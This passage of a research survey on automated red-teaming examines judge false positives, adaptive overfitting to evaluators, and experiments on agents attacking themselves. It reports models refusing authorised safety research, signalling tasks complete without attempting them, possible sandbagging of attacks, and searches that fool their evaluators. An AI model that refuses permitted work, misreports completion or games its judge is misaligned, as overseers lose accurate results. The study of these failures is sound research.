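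The correction has other limits. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/(t − f)², so halving the gap between t and f quadruples the variance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no failures in a batch where people confirmed 23. In that case the formula returns zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. A more basic limit for red-teaming is that t and f must be measured on the kind of conversations the generator produces. If the tester measures f on ordinary conversations and the generator has learned to trigger the judge's errors, the corrected rate will still be too high.

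Leaving refusals out of the count works only if the generator refuses at random. Suppose it refuses the 40% of tests with the most plainly harmful goals, and the target would break on 60% of those and 10% of the rest. The true break rate over all goals is still 30%, but the suite reports 13.5% for the remaining tests. Weak attempts are harder to handle because they aren't flagged the way refusals are. If a fifth of the written tests in the original example are weak and never break the target, the reported rate falls from 18.3% to 15.2%.

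Refusals can also hide the effect of repeated tries. If the flawless agent faces 50 tries per goal, the judge errs 2% of the time, and the generator refuses 40% of the goals outright, the suite reports a success rate of 38%. That rate looks moderate, but every success it counts is a judge error.

### What repeated verdicts give away

So far, the generator has benefited only from luck. Statisticians have also studied what happens when someone uses earlier results to choose what to test next, which they call *adaptive data analysis*. Their usual example is a *holdout set*, a batch of data that an analyst sets aside to check a finding. The first check is sound, but the analyst's later choices depend partly on the holdout set, so it gradually stops being an independent test.

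In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout set but no better than chance on fresh data.

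Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. When a result is about the same on both sets, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. When they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. Suppose the analyst asks m questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth with probability at least 1 − β. While the budget lasts, it is enough for the holdout set to have a size n of order

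(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The first factor is roughly how much data m questions would require if the analyst had fixed them all in advance. The second is how much that amount must increase to let the analyst adapt. The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so it can be very large, but the required data grows roughly with the square root of the number of times the analyst overfits.

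Even yes-or-no answers let a generator adapt to its evaluator, because k answers can form 2ᵏ different sequences and the generator can respond to each with a different test. Dwork and colleagues show that an error with probability β for any analysis fixed in advance can become up to 2ᵏ times as likely. Ten answers could turn a one-in-a-million error into about one in a thousand. If at most B of m answers are yes, the factor is at most mᴮ, which is usually far smaller than 2ᵐ. These are upper bounds, and the increase for an ordinary generator may be far below them.

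The bound also suggests that the order of the verdicts matters. A generator that receives only yes-or-no verdicts and stops at its first yes has seen only noes until then. It could have written the same list of tests in advance, so the verdicts add nothing to the risk from repeated tries. The verdicts begin to leak information about the judge when the generator reuses its successes on other goals. It can then compare tests that got a yes with tests that got a no, and some of the differences will reflect how the judge decides.

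*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how little feedback this takes. In a machine learning competition, a public leaderboard scores entrants' predictions against n hidden labels. An attacker submits k lists of random guesses and uses the scores only to discard the lists that got fewer than half of the labels right. The attacker then takes a majority vote among the remaining lists. Each of these is slightly better than chance on the leaderboard's labels, and the vote combines their small advantages. The final list beats chance by an amount of order √(k/n), although the attacker has learned nothing that would help with new cases. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000, the attack raised the public score well above chance and left the score on the other 8,000 near 50%.

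The Ladder is their defence. It publishes a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. After k entries, the published best score is off by at most an amount of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

with high probability, however cleverly the entrant adapts. With an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with √k, so going from ten entries to a thousand multiplies it by ten. With the Ladder and 4,000 labels, the bound grows by about 13%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log(k)/n), so some loss from repeated use is unavoidable. The protection also assumes one account per entrant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts. Fresh generator sessions that each get their own feedback and pool what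 they learn would be in much the same position as one entrant with many accounts.

Language models behave like the analyst in these papers. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) put them in a loop that writes, scores and revises programs, and found that leading models fitted their programs to the benchmark's particular settings without being told to attack it. The *EdgeBench* team saw agents use feedback to recover hidden answers, so they cut or aggregated the feedback and limited the number of submissions, which they say reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

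### Where the analogy breaks down

All of these guarantees concern the difference between a score on a finite sample and the score that the same measure would give on unlimited data. They do not cover an error in the measure itself. With unlimited tests and no refusals, the bank's reported rate settles at st + (1 − s)f, and its distance from the true rate s is

(1 − s)f − s(1 − t)

This expression does not include the number of tests. A judge that counts a sample letter with an invented balance as a disclosure will make the same mistake in the ten-thousandth conversation as in the first. Thresholdout and the Ladder would not correct it, because they protect the judge's average verdict, which includes that mistake.

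The theory applies more directly to the finite, reused parts of a red-team suite. If a generator trains on 50 goals, the tester can hold out another 50 to test whether the generator's methods carry over. This checks for overfitting to the goals, but checking for overfitting to the judge still requires a held-out evaluator. The theory also applies to the people who build the judge. If they repeatedly adjust its rubric until it agrees with the same 100 human labels, the agreement will overstate how good the judge is.

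Red-teaming also has a different purpose from data analysis, where a pattern that holds in only one sample is worthless. If a generator finds one strange sentence that makes the bank's agent reveal a real balance, it has found a leak, even if the sentence works on no other agent. The generator is supposed to fit its tests closely to the target, so only fitting them to the judge is an error. Generalisation matters when the tester wants to estimate how often the agent will fail, or to compare it with another agent.

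### Optimising a learned reward

Research on *reward models* examines cases where the measure itself is wrong. A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers use its score to improve a chatbot. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a system is optimised too far against that score. Because people's judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label the training data for smaller "proxy" models. As they optimised against a proxy, both scores rose at first, but then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

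One of their methods was to draw n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, which is nearly what a generator does when it makes n attempts. They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, and found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and selection beyond that point makes the answers worse. Larger proxies and proxies with more training data held up better. A larger model producing the answers did not exploit the proxy noticeably more, although the researchers compared only two sizes and all the models were small by current standards.

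Gao and colleagues also consider a proxy that equals the gold score plus random noise. With normally distributed scores, a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of each gain in the proxy score would be real, where X is the gold score and Z the noise. If the two varied equally, half of every gain would be real and the gold score would never fall. It did fall, so such noise cannot be the whole explanation. Similarly, if a red-team judge's precision merely falls short of expectations as the search goes on, random noise may be enough to explain it. If the number of real failures falls while reported successes rise, the generator has probably found a systematic error in the judge. The OpenAI generator that learned to satisfy the Moderation API while missing its goal shows how far two measures of success can diverge.

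*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model, so removing the visible score does not remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to the picture. They prove that the real gain from optimisation is at most of order

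√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation has no more information about people's preferences to draw on. More data helps very slowly. Doubling the achievable gain means raising M to about its fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve fitted the results closely.

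This suggests that a tester can run only a limited search against a judge built from a few hundred human labels before the judge's verdicts need a fresh check. But the proof assumes that the comparisons were chosen without knowledge of the scores. A generator that queries the judge after each attempt breaks that assumption, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive data collection to future work.

### How much feedback a generator needs

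These results limit how misleading a score can become, but they don't give the number of verdicts a generator needs to find a real fault, or how detailed those verdicts must be. If every attempt had the same fixed chance s of success, the generator would need 1/s attempts on average, with or without feedback. Feedback helps to the extent that failed attempts indicate where to look next, which depends on the target.

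A bare verdict carries little information when success is rare. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each yes or no carries about 0.08 bits on average, compared with a full bit when the odds are even. This slows the generator's learning about both the judge and the target (the bank's agent). The target's trace carries much more information, mostly about the target. A designer could reasonably show the generator the trace and withhold the judge's reasons, but the trace and verdict together still reveal something about the judge's criteria, and the theory gives no estimate of how much.

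The best evidence that a generator can manage on little feedback comes from outside red-teaming. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), agents tried to improve machine learning models and received either full numerical scores or a single bit, as in the Ladder. The agents with one bit did as well or better. Instructions of 32 tokens (about two dozen words) were also enough to reproduce most of an agent's improvement, and the researchers argue that a result with such a short description has little room to overfit. The agents did overfit when they had access to the validation data. But they were improving a model gradually, so even a failed experiment was probably close to a useful one. In red-teaming, a leak may depend on a single odd request, and the generator may get no similar hint before finding it. Zhou and colleagues' generator did report more failures when it could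 read full traces.

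## Experiments on when a generator refuses or holds back

The 40% refusal rate in the bank example was an assumption, but Kang and colleagues measured refusals in working red-team loops. They also found that, in every set-up and domain they tested, the next attack succeeded more often when a separate generator wrote it than when the target's own session did. The reason is less clear, partly because the paper never defines a refusal.

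### Dividing the work after a failed attack

Suppose the bank's agent has just declined to tell Reyes what is in Adler's account. The agent's own session is well suited to act as the critic and diagnose why the attack failed, because it still contains the agent's instructions, the account record it opened and perhaps its reasoning. A critic in another session receives only what the surrounding software passes on. But the agent's session also contains its safety rules, which may interfere if it has to act as the proposer and write the next attack.

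Kang and colleagues compared three arrangements for writing the diagnosis and the next attack. In the *fully external* arrangement, sessions separate from the target's do both jobs. In the *split* arrangement, the target's session writes the diagnosis and a separate generator writes the attack. The generator receives the goal, the diagnosis and the history of earlier attacks, but not the rest of the target's context. In the *self-attacking* arrangement, the target's session does both jobs. The same model filled every role within each comparison.

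The tests came from four of the 14 domains in DTap, a benchmark of 3,876 red-teaming tasks. The four were telecoms, workflow, customer relationship management and code. Some tasks involved *direct misuse*, where the user gives the agent a harmful instruction, and the rest involved indirect prompt injection. The experiment used the benchmark's oracles, which Chen and colleagues designed by hand for each task, to check whether an attack had succeeded.

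The table shows the attack success rates. Google ADK, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw are *frameworks*, software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent.

| Attacks and set-up | Fully external | Split | Self-attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 57.3% | 63.2% | 46.2% |
| Direct misuse, overall | 73.1% | 76.0% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 42.5% | 43.5% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 75.7% | 85.5% | 60.6% |
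| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 80.5% | 86.2% | 56.7% |
| Indirect injection, overall | 49.4% | 56.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 26.8% | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 55.5% | 66.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 56.8% | 61.4% | 42.7% |

Moving the diagnosis into the target's session raised the overall rate by 5.9 points, and moving the proposal there as well lowered it by 17 points. Moving only the diagnosis helped more with indirect injection than with direct misuse. Kang and colleagues suggest that indirect attacks more often fail because of something the target encountered along the way, such as a document or a tool error, which an outside critic may not be able to reconstruct.

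The results point in the same direction in all six rows for individual set-ups, but the exact sizes of the differences should be read with caution. The paper does not give the number of tasks, the number of attempts allowed or any margin of error, and its checklist includes these among the details still to be supplied. For direct misuse, no single weighting of the three set-ups reproduces all the overall rates, so either the mix of tasks differed between arrangements or the averages use weights that the paper does not explain.

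The largest effects may come from a very small sample. Direct workflow attacks succeeded 44.4% of the time in the fully external arrangement, 66.7% in the split one and 22.2% in the self-attacking one. These rates equal 4/9, 6/9 and 2/9, so the sample could be as small as nine tasks, or any multiple of nine. The paper's detailed workflow results cannot be used to check the sample size because they duplicate the telecoms results. In the telecoms results, the split arrangement did worse than the fully external one on some categories. For indirect attacks that sought improper refunds, it lowered success in all three set-ups, in one case from 61.9% to 28.6%.

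### What the refusal rates measure

The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% in the split arrangement to 47.8% in the self-attacking one, and the share of steps rose from 10.1% to 33.0%. These averages combine three different patterns. GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw went from almost no refusals to refusing on 84.0% of tasks. The same model with the OpenAI Agents SDK refused on only 3.6% of tasks when it had to attack itself. Gemini refused on 71% to 80% of tasks in every arrangement, so separating the roles had little effect on it. A tester therefore cannot apply a single GPT-5.1 refusal rate to a new red-team, since the framework can matter as much as the model.

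Refusal rates also don't reliably show how much attack success was lost. When GPT-5.1 wrote its own attacks, it lost 24.9 points on direct misuse and 22.0 on indirect injection with the Agents SDK, and 29.5 and 18.7 with OpenClaw. These losses are similar, although it refused more than twenty times as often with OpenClaw. Kang and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the overall gap to explicit refusal. That may be right for OpenClaw, but something else must explain nearly all of the loss with the Agents SDK, and it could also contribute to the loss with OpenClaw.

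It is unclear what counted as a refusal. The main text refers to an appendix for an operational definition, but the appendix contains only more rates, and the checklist includes the criteria for detecting refusals among the missing details. "Task-level refusal" could mean that the generator never produced a test, or that it declined once and produced one on the next attempt.

The OpenClaw figures point to the looser meaning. If 84.0% of tasks involved a refusal and at least 42.7% ended in a successful attack, and both rates cover the same tasks, then more than a quarter of all tasks included a refusal but still ended in a successful attack. Using 84% in the earlier formula for refusal bias would therefore overcorrect, because that formula treats every refused test as lost.

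Some of these refusals may have come from the target rather than the generator. Chen and colleagues found that agents built on Google ADK and the OpenAI Agents SDK often refused a harmful action only after carrying it out. A refusal detector that read the whole record would count such a case as a refusal, even though the generator's attack had succeeded. This could account for some of Gemini's refusals, which were frequent wherever the proposer ran. Kang and colleagues do not report which agent refused in each case.

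### Why weak attempts are an interpretation

The main evidence for weak attempts comes from the Agents SDK set-up. The target's session diagnosed its failure and almost never declined to write the next attack, but its attacks succeeded much less often than a separate generator's. Kang and colleagues infer from these success rates that the session weakened or left out the strategy its own diagnosis called for. They do not report how many attacks failed to follow the diagnosis, and they describe the shortfall as consistent with sandbagging rather than as proof of it.

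The two setups differed in more than whether the context contained safety rules. The separate generator could be given instructions written for attacking, and it received the history of earlier attempts. The paper does not specify whether the target's session had the same help. A session set up to serve a bank's customers might write poor attacks only because its context doesn't prepare it to write them. A refusal detector that missed polite or partial refusals would also make a model that refused look like one that complied badly.

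Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, directly observed weak attempts by a generator and explains them without assuming it was reluctant to attack. He fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to write attacks and ran it in long conversations with a target. After about 15 turns, the generator began to drop its goal and copy the target's courteous tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights, and its messages no longer contained any attack. He attributes this to having trained it on single messages, while in conversation its context filled up with the target's polite replies. He did not test this explanation, but he shortened the conversations to ten rounds and added an instruction to stay on the goal.

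Agents also stop early for reasons that don't look like refusal. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against his own deliberately insecure server. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small coding model, declared the job finished before it had broken into all three services in 52 of its runs. A small model that loses track of its task would behave this way, though someone who expected sandbagging could interpret the same behavior as sandbagging.

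Two additions to the design would help separate these explanations. People could read each diagnosis next to the attack that followed, without knowing which arrangement produced the pair, and mark whether the attack carried out the strategy. The experimenters could also give the target's session harmless goals, like the ones in the OpenAI experiments. If that session still wrote worse tests than a separate generator, the target's safety training would probably not be the cause.

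### What a diagnosis can carry across

The split arrangement recovers some of the information a generator loses through isolation by passing it a short diagnosis. To find out what made the diagnosis useful, Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from its context before asking for a diagnosis. They left the rest of the record in place and kept the proposer external.

| Set-up and attack | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Loss |
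|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code, direct | 42% | 25% | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code, indirect | 31% | 17% | 14 points |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK, direct | 71% | 65% | 6 points |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK, indirect | 82% | 67% | 15 points |

GPT-5.1's rates differ from those in the main experiment, where the same setup reached 85.5% and 66.1%, so this test presumably used different tasks or a different number of attempts. The comparison within each row still indicates that the reasoning helped.

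This makes it less certain that the critic has to be the target's own session. An outside critic with a full copy of the target's reasoning might do just as well, and a designer could then keep all three roles apart. The experiment did not include that arrangement. It would also require access to the target's reasoning, which developers do not always release to outsiders. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models for their tests at the UK AI Security Institute, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

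A diagnosis also gives the generator information that a real attacker would lack. After a refusal, Reyes would know only that the bank's agent had turned him down. The generator would learn that an identity check had stopped it, and possibly which words in the request had prompted the check. The split arrangement is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed. A tester who wants that estimate should leave the diagnosis out and accept a lower success rate.

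The cost of letting the target attack itself may also be shrinking. In a smaller study with GPT-5.5, on a selected subset of tasks, the split arrangement again did best:

| Set-up and attack | Fully external | Split | Self-attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, direct | 56.0% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, indirect | 37.8% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, direct | 57.4% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
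| OpenClaw, indirect | 41.3% | 52.6% | 42.0% |

For GPT-5.5, only the top-ranked arrangement is the same as before, although Kang and colleagues describe the whole ordering as unchanged. The self-attacking arrangement beat the fully external one in three of the four rows, so separating the roles completely was usually the worst of the three choices. On direct misuse, the self-attacking arrangement trailed the split one by 3.7 and 2.4 points, compared with 24.9 and 29.5 for GPT-5.1. Kang and colleagues give no refusal rates for GPT-5.5, and the tasks differ, so the figures don't show whether the newer model refused less or wrote better attacks.

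The experiment leaves out a fourth arrangement, in which an outside critic diagnoses the failure and the target's session writes the next attack. Testing it would show whether writing the diagnosis affects the attack that follows. A session that has just explained which of its rules blocked a request may be less willing, or less able, to work around that rule.

### Knowing the criteria

In all of these arrangements, the generator receives the goal but not the oracle's checks. The 17-point gap is therefore evidence about isolating the generator from the target's session, but not about hiding the evaluator's criteria. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the judges' scores from his generator so that it could not adapt to them, but he did not run a version in which it saw them.

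Souly and colleagues come closer to testing the criteria. They adapted Petri to simulate a coding assistant deployed inside Anthropic, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the generator. They wanted to know whether the target would quietly sabotage the AI research it was asked to help with. The generator's brief for each scenario described how a misaligned target and an aligned one would behave. Its general instructions also told it to look for misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with the goals the developers intended.

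Because of this knowledge, the generator sometimes rewrote ordinary research tasks, such as improving a model's mathematics, into something more objectionable. In one case, it turned the mathematics task into a project to make models solve pupils' homework instead of teaching the pupils, and targets sometimes refused to help. These changes made the research less routine, although the suite was supposed to measure how a target handles routine research.

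The researchers then removed the criteria and the instruction to find misalignment, and told the generator that the task was meant to be benign. Refusals by the target fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5. Because the researchers made all the changes together, the effect of the criteria cannot be separated from that of the instruction. The target's refusal rate is also weak evidence about whether the generator was learning to satisfy a judge. Still, the homework case shows that a generator can skew a test towards the criteria without feedback from the evaluator, because its brief describes what the tester hopes to find.

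### When the work is authorised

A safety-trained model may refuse to write attacks even for an authorized tester. In preliminary runs, Owiredu-Ashley found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write them, so he trained his own generator. He does not give the number of requests or the version of the model. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this figure describes an older model. With OpenClaw, GPT-5.1 refused almost nothing when it worked as a separate generator.

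Even his fine-tuned generator refused three times in 15 conversations, each time when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro. He reports this as three of ten possible turns, but the five conversations with Gemini averaged 8.2 rounds, so the rate is closer to three in 41. He suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered what remained of the generator's own safety training. If so, a generator that reads the target's replies can pick up the target's caution as well as its politeness. The lost rounds made Gemini's result look slightly better than it should have.

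Newer models have also refused safety work that involves no attack. When Souly and colleagues asked targets to help with safety research, such as writing training data or summarising experiments, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview frequently declined, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 did so far less. Refusals depended most on the purpose of the research, and the two newer models often objected to making other models less inclined to preserve themselves or to report wrongdoing. The overall refusal rate was the same whether the research would change the target itself or another model.

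Some of these refusals were easy to miss. When the target worked without a user, it had a tool for signalling that the task was complete, and both models often used it without attempting the task. A pipeline that relied on that signal would record the task as done. The models sometimes started the task after two or three automatic reminders.

The researchers also had models refuse to help with their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format text that described their test scenarios. It also refused to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use during a test, until a researcher added a file explaining why the research mattered. The Opus 4.5 preview refused even with the explanation. These are two anecdotes, but they concern authorised safety testing by a government institute. The institute had picked Sonnet 4.5 as the best generator in early trials, so a model can be good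 at one part of the work and refuse another.

### Explanations and approved access

An explanation can also coincide with more refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made to language models during a cyber-defence competition. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. They refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% of the others. Among requests containing a word associated with attacks, they refused 50.0% of those with such a mention and 28.7% of those without.

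This doesn't establish that mentioning authorisation caused the refusals, because students may have explained themselves mainly when they were asking for something that sounded dangerous. The published rates also imply that only about 140 requests mentioned authorisation, that about 30 of those were refused, and that the 50.0% figure rests on roughly ten requests. The refusal detector, a list of text patterns, marked 50% of a sample as refusals, while human readers marked 35%.

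Campbell and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by rewording the refused requests without mentioning authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, if only refused requests were retried, the rate could not have risen, and some would probably have got through on a second try without rewording. Resending the same requests unchanged would have shown how many. The study gives testers reason not to assume that stating authorisation will help, but it does not show that leaving it out would be better.

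Erdem told his four models that they were carrying out an authorised security assessment. If a model refused during the first two steps, his program repeated the authorisation and asked again. In 400 runs, no model kept refusing after that. He did no runs without the authorised framing, so the results don't show whether it prevented refusals or the models would have complied anyway. All four models were by then much less capable than the best models available.

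An earlier draft of his paper reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4. When he checked the logs, he found that all 91 of these "refusals" were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which had cut short 39 of the 100 runs. A red team that counts every missing test as a refusal could easily make the same mistake.

*RefusalBench* (2026), the most recent framing experiment here, used biological research requests rather than safety-testing tasks. It measured refusals under a baseline framing and four others, with 180 responses from each model per framing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 94% to 100% of the time under every framing. Amazon's Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the time under four framings and 87% under the fifth. That fifth framing also produced the highest refusal rates for Mistral Large 3, at 36%, and DeepSeek R1, at 31%. A tester who plans to rely on framing would therefore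 need to measure its effect on the particular generator, and perhaps choose another model if the refusal rate barely changes.

A developer can also establish authorisation outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access to its models for security work. Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Defenders whom OpenAI has vetted get fewer refusals from its *classifiers*, the separate filters that screen requests. The third level, in limited preview, provides GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained mainly to be more permissive, for authorised red-teaming and penetration testing. This level has stronger identity checks and monitoring for misuse.

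With approval of this kind, the model doesn't have to judge whether a claim of authorisation is true. The programme also shows that a refusal may come from a filter in front of the model, in which case a fresh session or a better explanation might not help. OpenAI gives examples of requests that get through at one level and not at another, but no refusal rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The programme covers attacks on software and networks, so a tester would have to try it to find out whether it makes a model more willing to write a fraudulent caller's lines for the bank's test.

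## Human checks of attacks that were selected or optimised by a judge

Measuring how often a judge flags harmless replies requires people to read those replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, is based on human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had already marked as harmful.

### How far each attack relies on a judge

The researchers ran five attack methods against four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set. They grouped the methods by the role a judge's verdicts play in each.

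GCG-REINFORCE uses the judge's score to guide its search. It repeatedly adjusts a string of text attached to the request, favouring adjustments that led to replies the judge scored as harmful. Best-of-N uses the judge only to select a reply. It sends many copies of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, with small random changes to the characters, and keeps the reply that the judge rates most harmful. Best-of-N does not learn from the verdicts, but a large enough batch will contain replies that the judge flags by mistake, as the formula for repeated tries predicts.

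The researchers treat the other three methods as independent of the judge. One sends the plain request, GCG adjusts the attached text to make the target more likely to begin by agreeing, and PAIR uses a second language model to write the attack. But the paper also describes PAIR as revising its prompts with feedback from the target and a judge. PAIR is independent of the judge only if it sends each prompt once and the judge scores the reply afterwards, which the paper calls the default configuration. A tester who lets PAIR revise its attack over several rounds should count it as judge-guided.

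The grouping is also imperfect, because a judge selected every reply that people labelled. To save labelling effort, the researchers used only replies that StrongREJECT, a judge trained to grade attacks, scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They sampled repeated replies even to the plain requests, so the judge selected those replies too.

### What people found in the flagged replies

The labellers rated how fully the target complied with each request, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, regardless of whether its information was correct. Replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves, and contractors who had passed a short test labelled 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the contractors' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

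By these labels, 1,437 of the 6,642 replies (22%) were harmful. The paper gives 78% as the harmful share and 22% as the harmless one, but it probably swapped the two, because it reports that the number of replies falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. (It also gives the total once as 6,442, but the two batches add up to 6,642.) If the counts are right, StrongREJECT's precision on this sample was only 22%, even though a partial answer full of caveats would have counted as harmful.

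The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

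Changing the threshold for a "harmful" verdict wouldn't have helped much. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful reply above a harmless one 64% of the time when the attack was GCG, and 48% of the time when it was GCG-REINFORCE. The attacks differ mainly in that GCG-REINFORCE is guided by a judge's score, and judge exploitation would produce such a gap. However, this result comes from one judge and one target, and judges also did poorly on plain requests, where nothing had been optimised against them.

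These errors change which attack looks best. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the methods, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that method to correct for false positives.

Human-rated harm also did not rise steadily as the attacks continued to optimise. This is weaker evidence of judge exploitation than it may seem, because all the replies had already passed StrongREJECT. In most of the early ones, the target had therefore already stopped refusing, and further optimisation had less left to gain. The researchers suggest that attacks work mainly by breaking the refusal, without making the reply that follows more harmful. The judges' scores did not rise consistently either, whereas in the reward-model experiments the sign of over-optimisation was a proxy score that kept rising while the true score fell.

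### How much the coin flip proves

Every harmless reply in the balanced test was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. A judge that makes similar mistakes would get most of these wrong even if it did well on ordinary replies. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the same HarmBench classifier on 596 replies that no judge had filtered, and it matched the majority of three human labellers on 90% of them. That set was built to validate this classifier, so the 90% probably overstates its accuracy. Still, "coin flip" describes only how well judges sort replies that another judge has flagged. The balanced test is harder, and it is more relevant to a red team because the successes a red team reports are all flagged replies.

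The study provides little evidence about missed harms, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT rated safe. Its judges are also specialised classifiers that were no longer new in 2026, and the researchers left out proprietary models, partly because submitting harmful requests often got their accounts suspended. The result could therefore greatly understate how well a current frontier model would judge replies with a detailed rubric.

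### A search that fooled its evaluator

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) collects many different attacks in a grid, with one cell for each combination of a type of harm, such as fraud, and a style of attack, such as role play. A language model rewrites a prompt from the grid to suit another cell, the target model responds to the new prompt, and an evaluator decides whether that prompt replaces the one already in that cell.

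In the first version, the evaluator was a classifier that scored each prompt by the probability that the target's reply was unsafe. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about surprising AI behaviour, includes an account from Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the developers. He says the search found prompts so unlike normal text that they confused both the target and the evaluator. The evaluator began to mark safe replies as unsafe, and the grid filled with attacks that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that reads the replies to the old and new prompts and picks the more harmful reply. Samvelyan says this judge was harder to fool.

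An experiment in *Rainbow Teaming* fits his account. Attacks selected using the probability assigned by Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, scored higher with Llama Guard but lower with GPT-4 than attacks selected by the comparison judge. The score-based search also nearly stopped replacing prompts once it had reached Llama Guard's maximum, while the comparison judge could always select something worse. But the two versions used different judge models and gave them different questions, so either change could explain the improvement. A comparison judge can also make mistakes. Given a refusal by the bank's agent and a sample letter with an invented balance, it might well pick the letter as the more harmful reply.

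Four of the paper's authors also labelled 100 replies without knowing the automated rates. They counted 70% as successful attacks, against 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard, and they agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with one another. These results support the published system, which uses the comparison judge by default. Nobody reports a human count of false positives among the attacks that the score-based version counted as successful.

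The model that rewrote the prompts was in effect completely isolated from the evaluator. According to the published algorithm, it received a prompt and a category, but no rubric or score. An ordinary program kept the prompts that scored well, and this selection was enough to fill the grid with the evaluator's mistakes. Best-of-N has no generator that could read a rubric. Hiding the criteria therefore does not prevent judge exploitation if the judge's verdicts still decide which attacks are kept.

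Isolation does help when the error comes from text that the designer can withhold from the evaluator. Dharna and colleagues also describe ACES, a system that writes programming puzzles and has a second model label the skills each one needs. The generator began adding comments that listed skills the code did not involve, and the second model labelled the puzzles accordingly. The developers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. A designer can likewise hide the generator's claims from a red-team judge, but the judge has to see the target's reply, which was the misleading material in Rainbow Teaming.

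### Audits of newer judges

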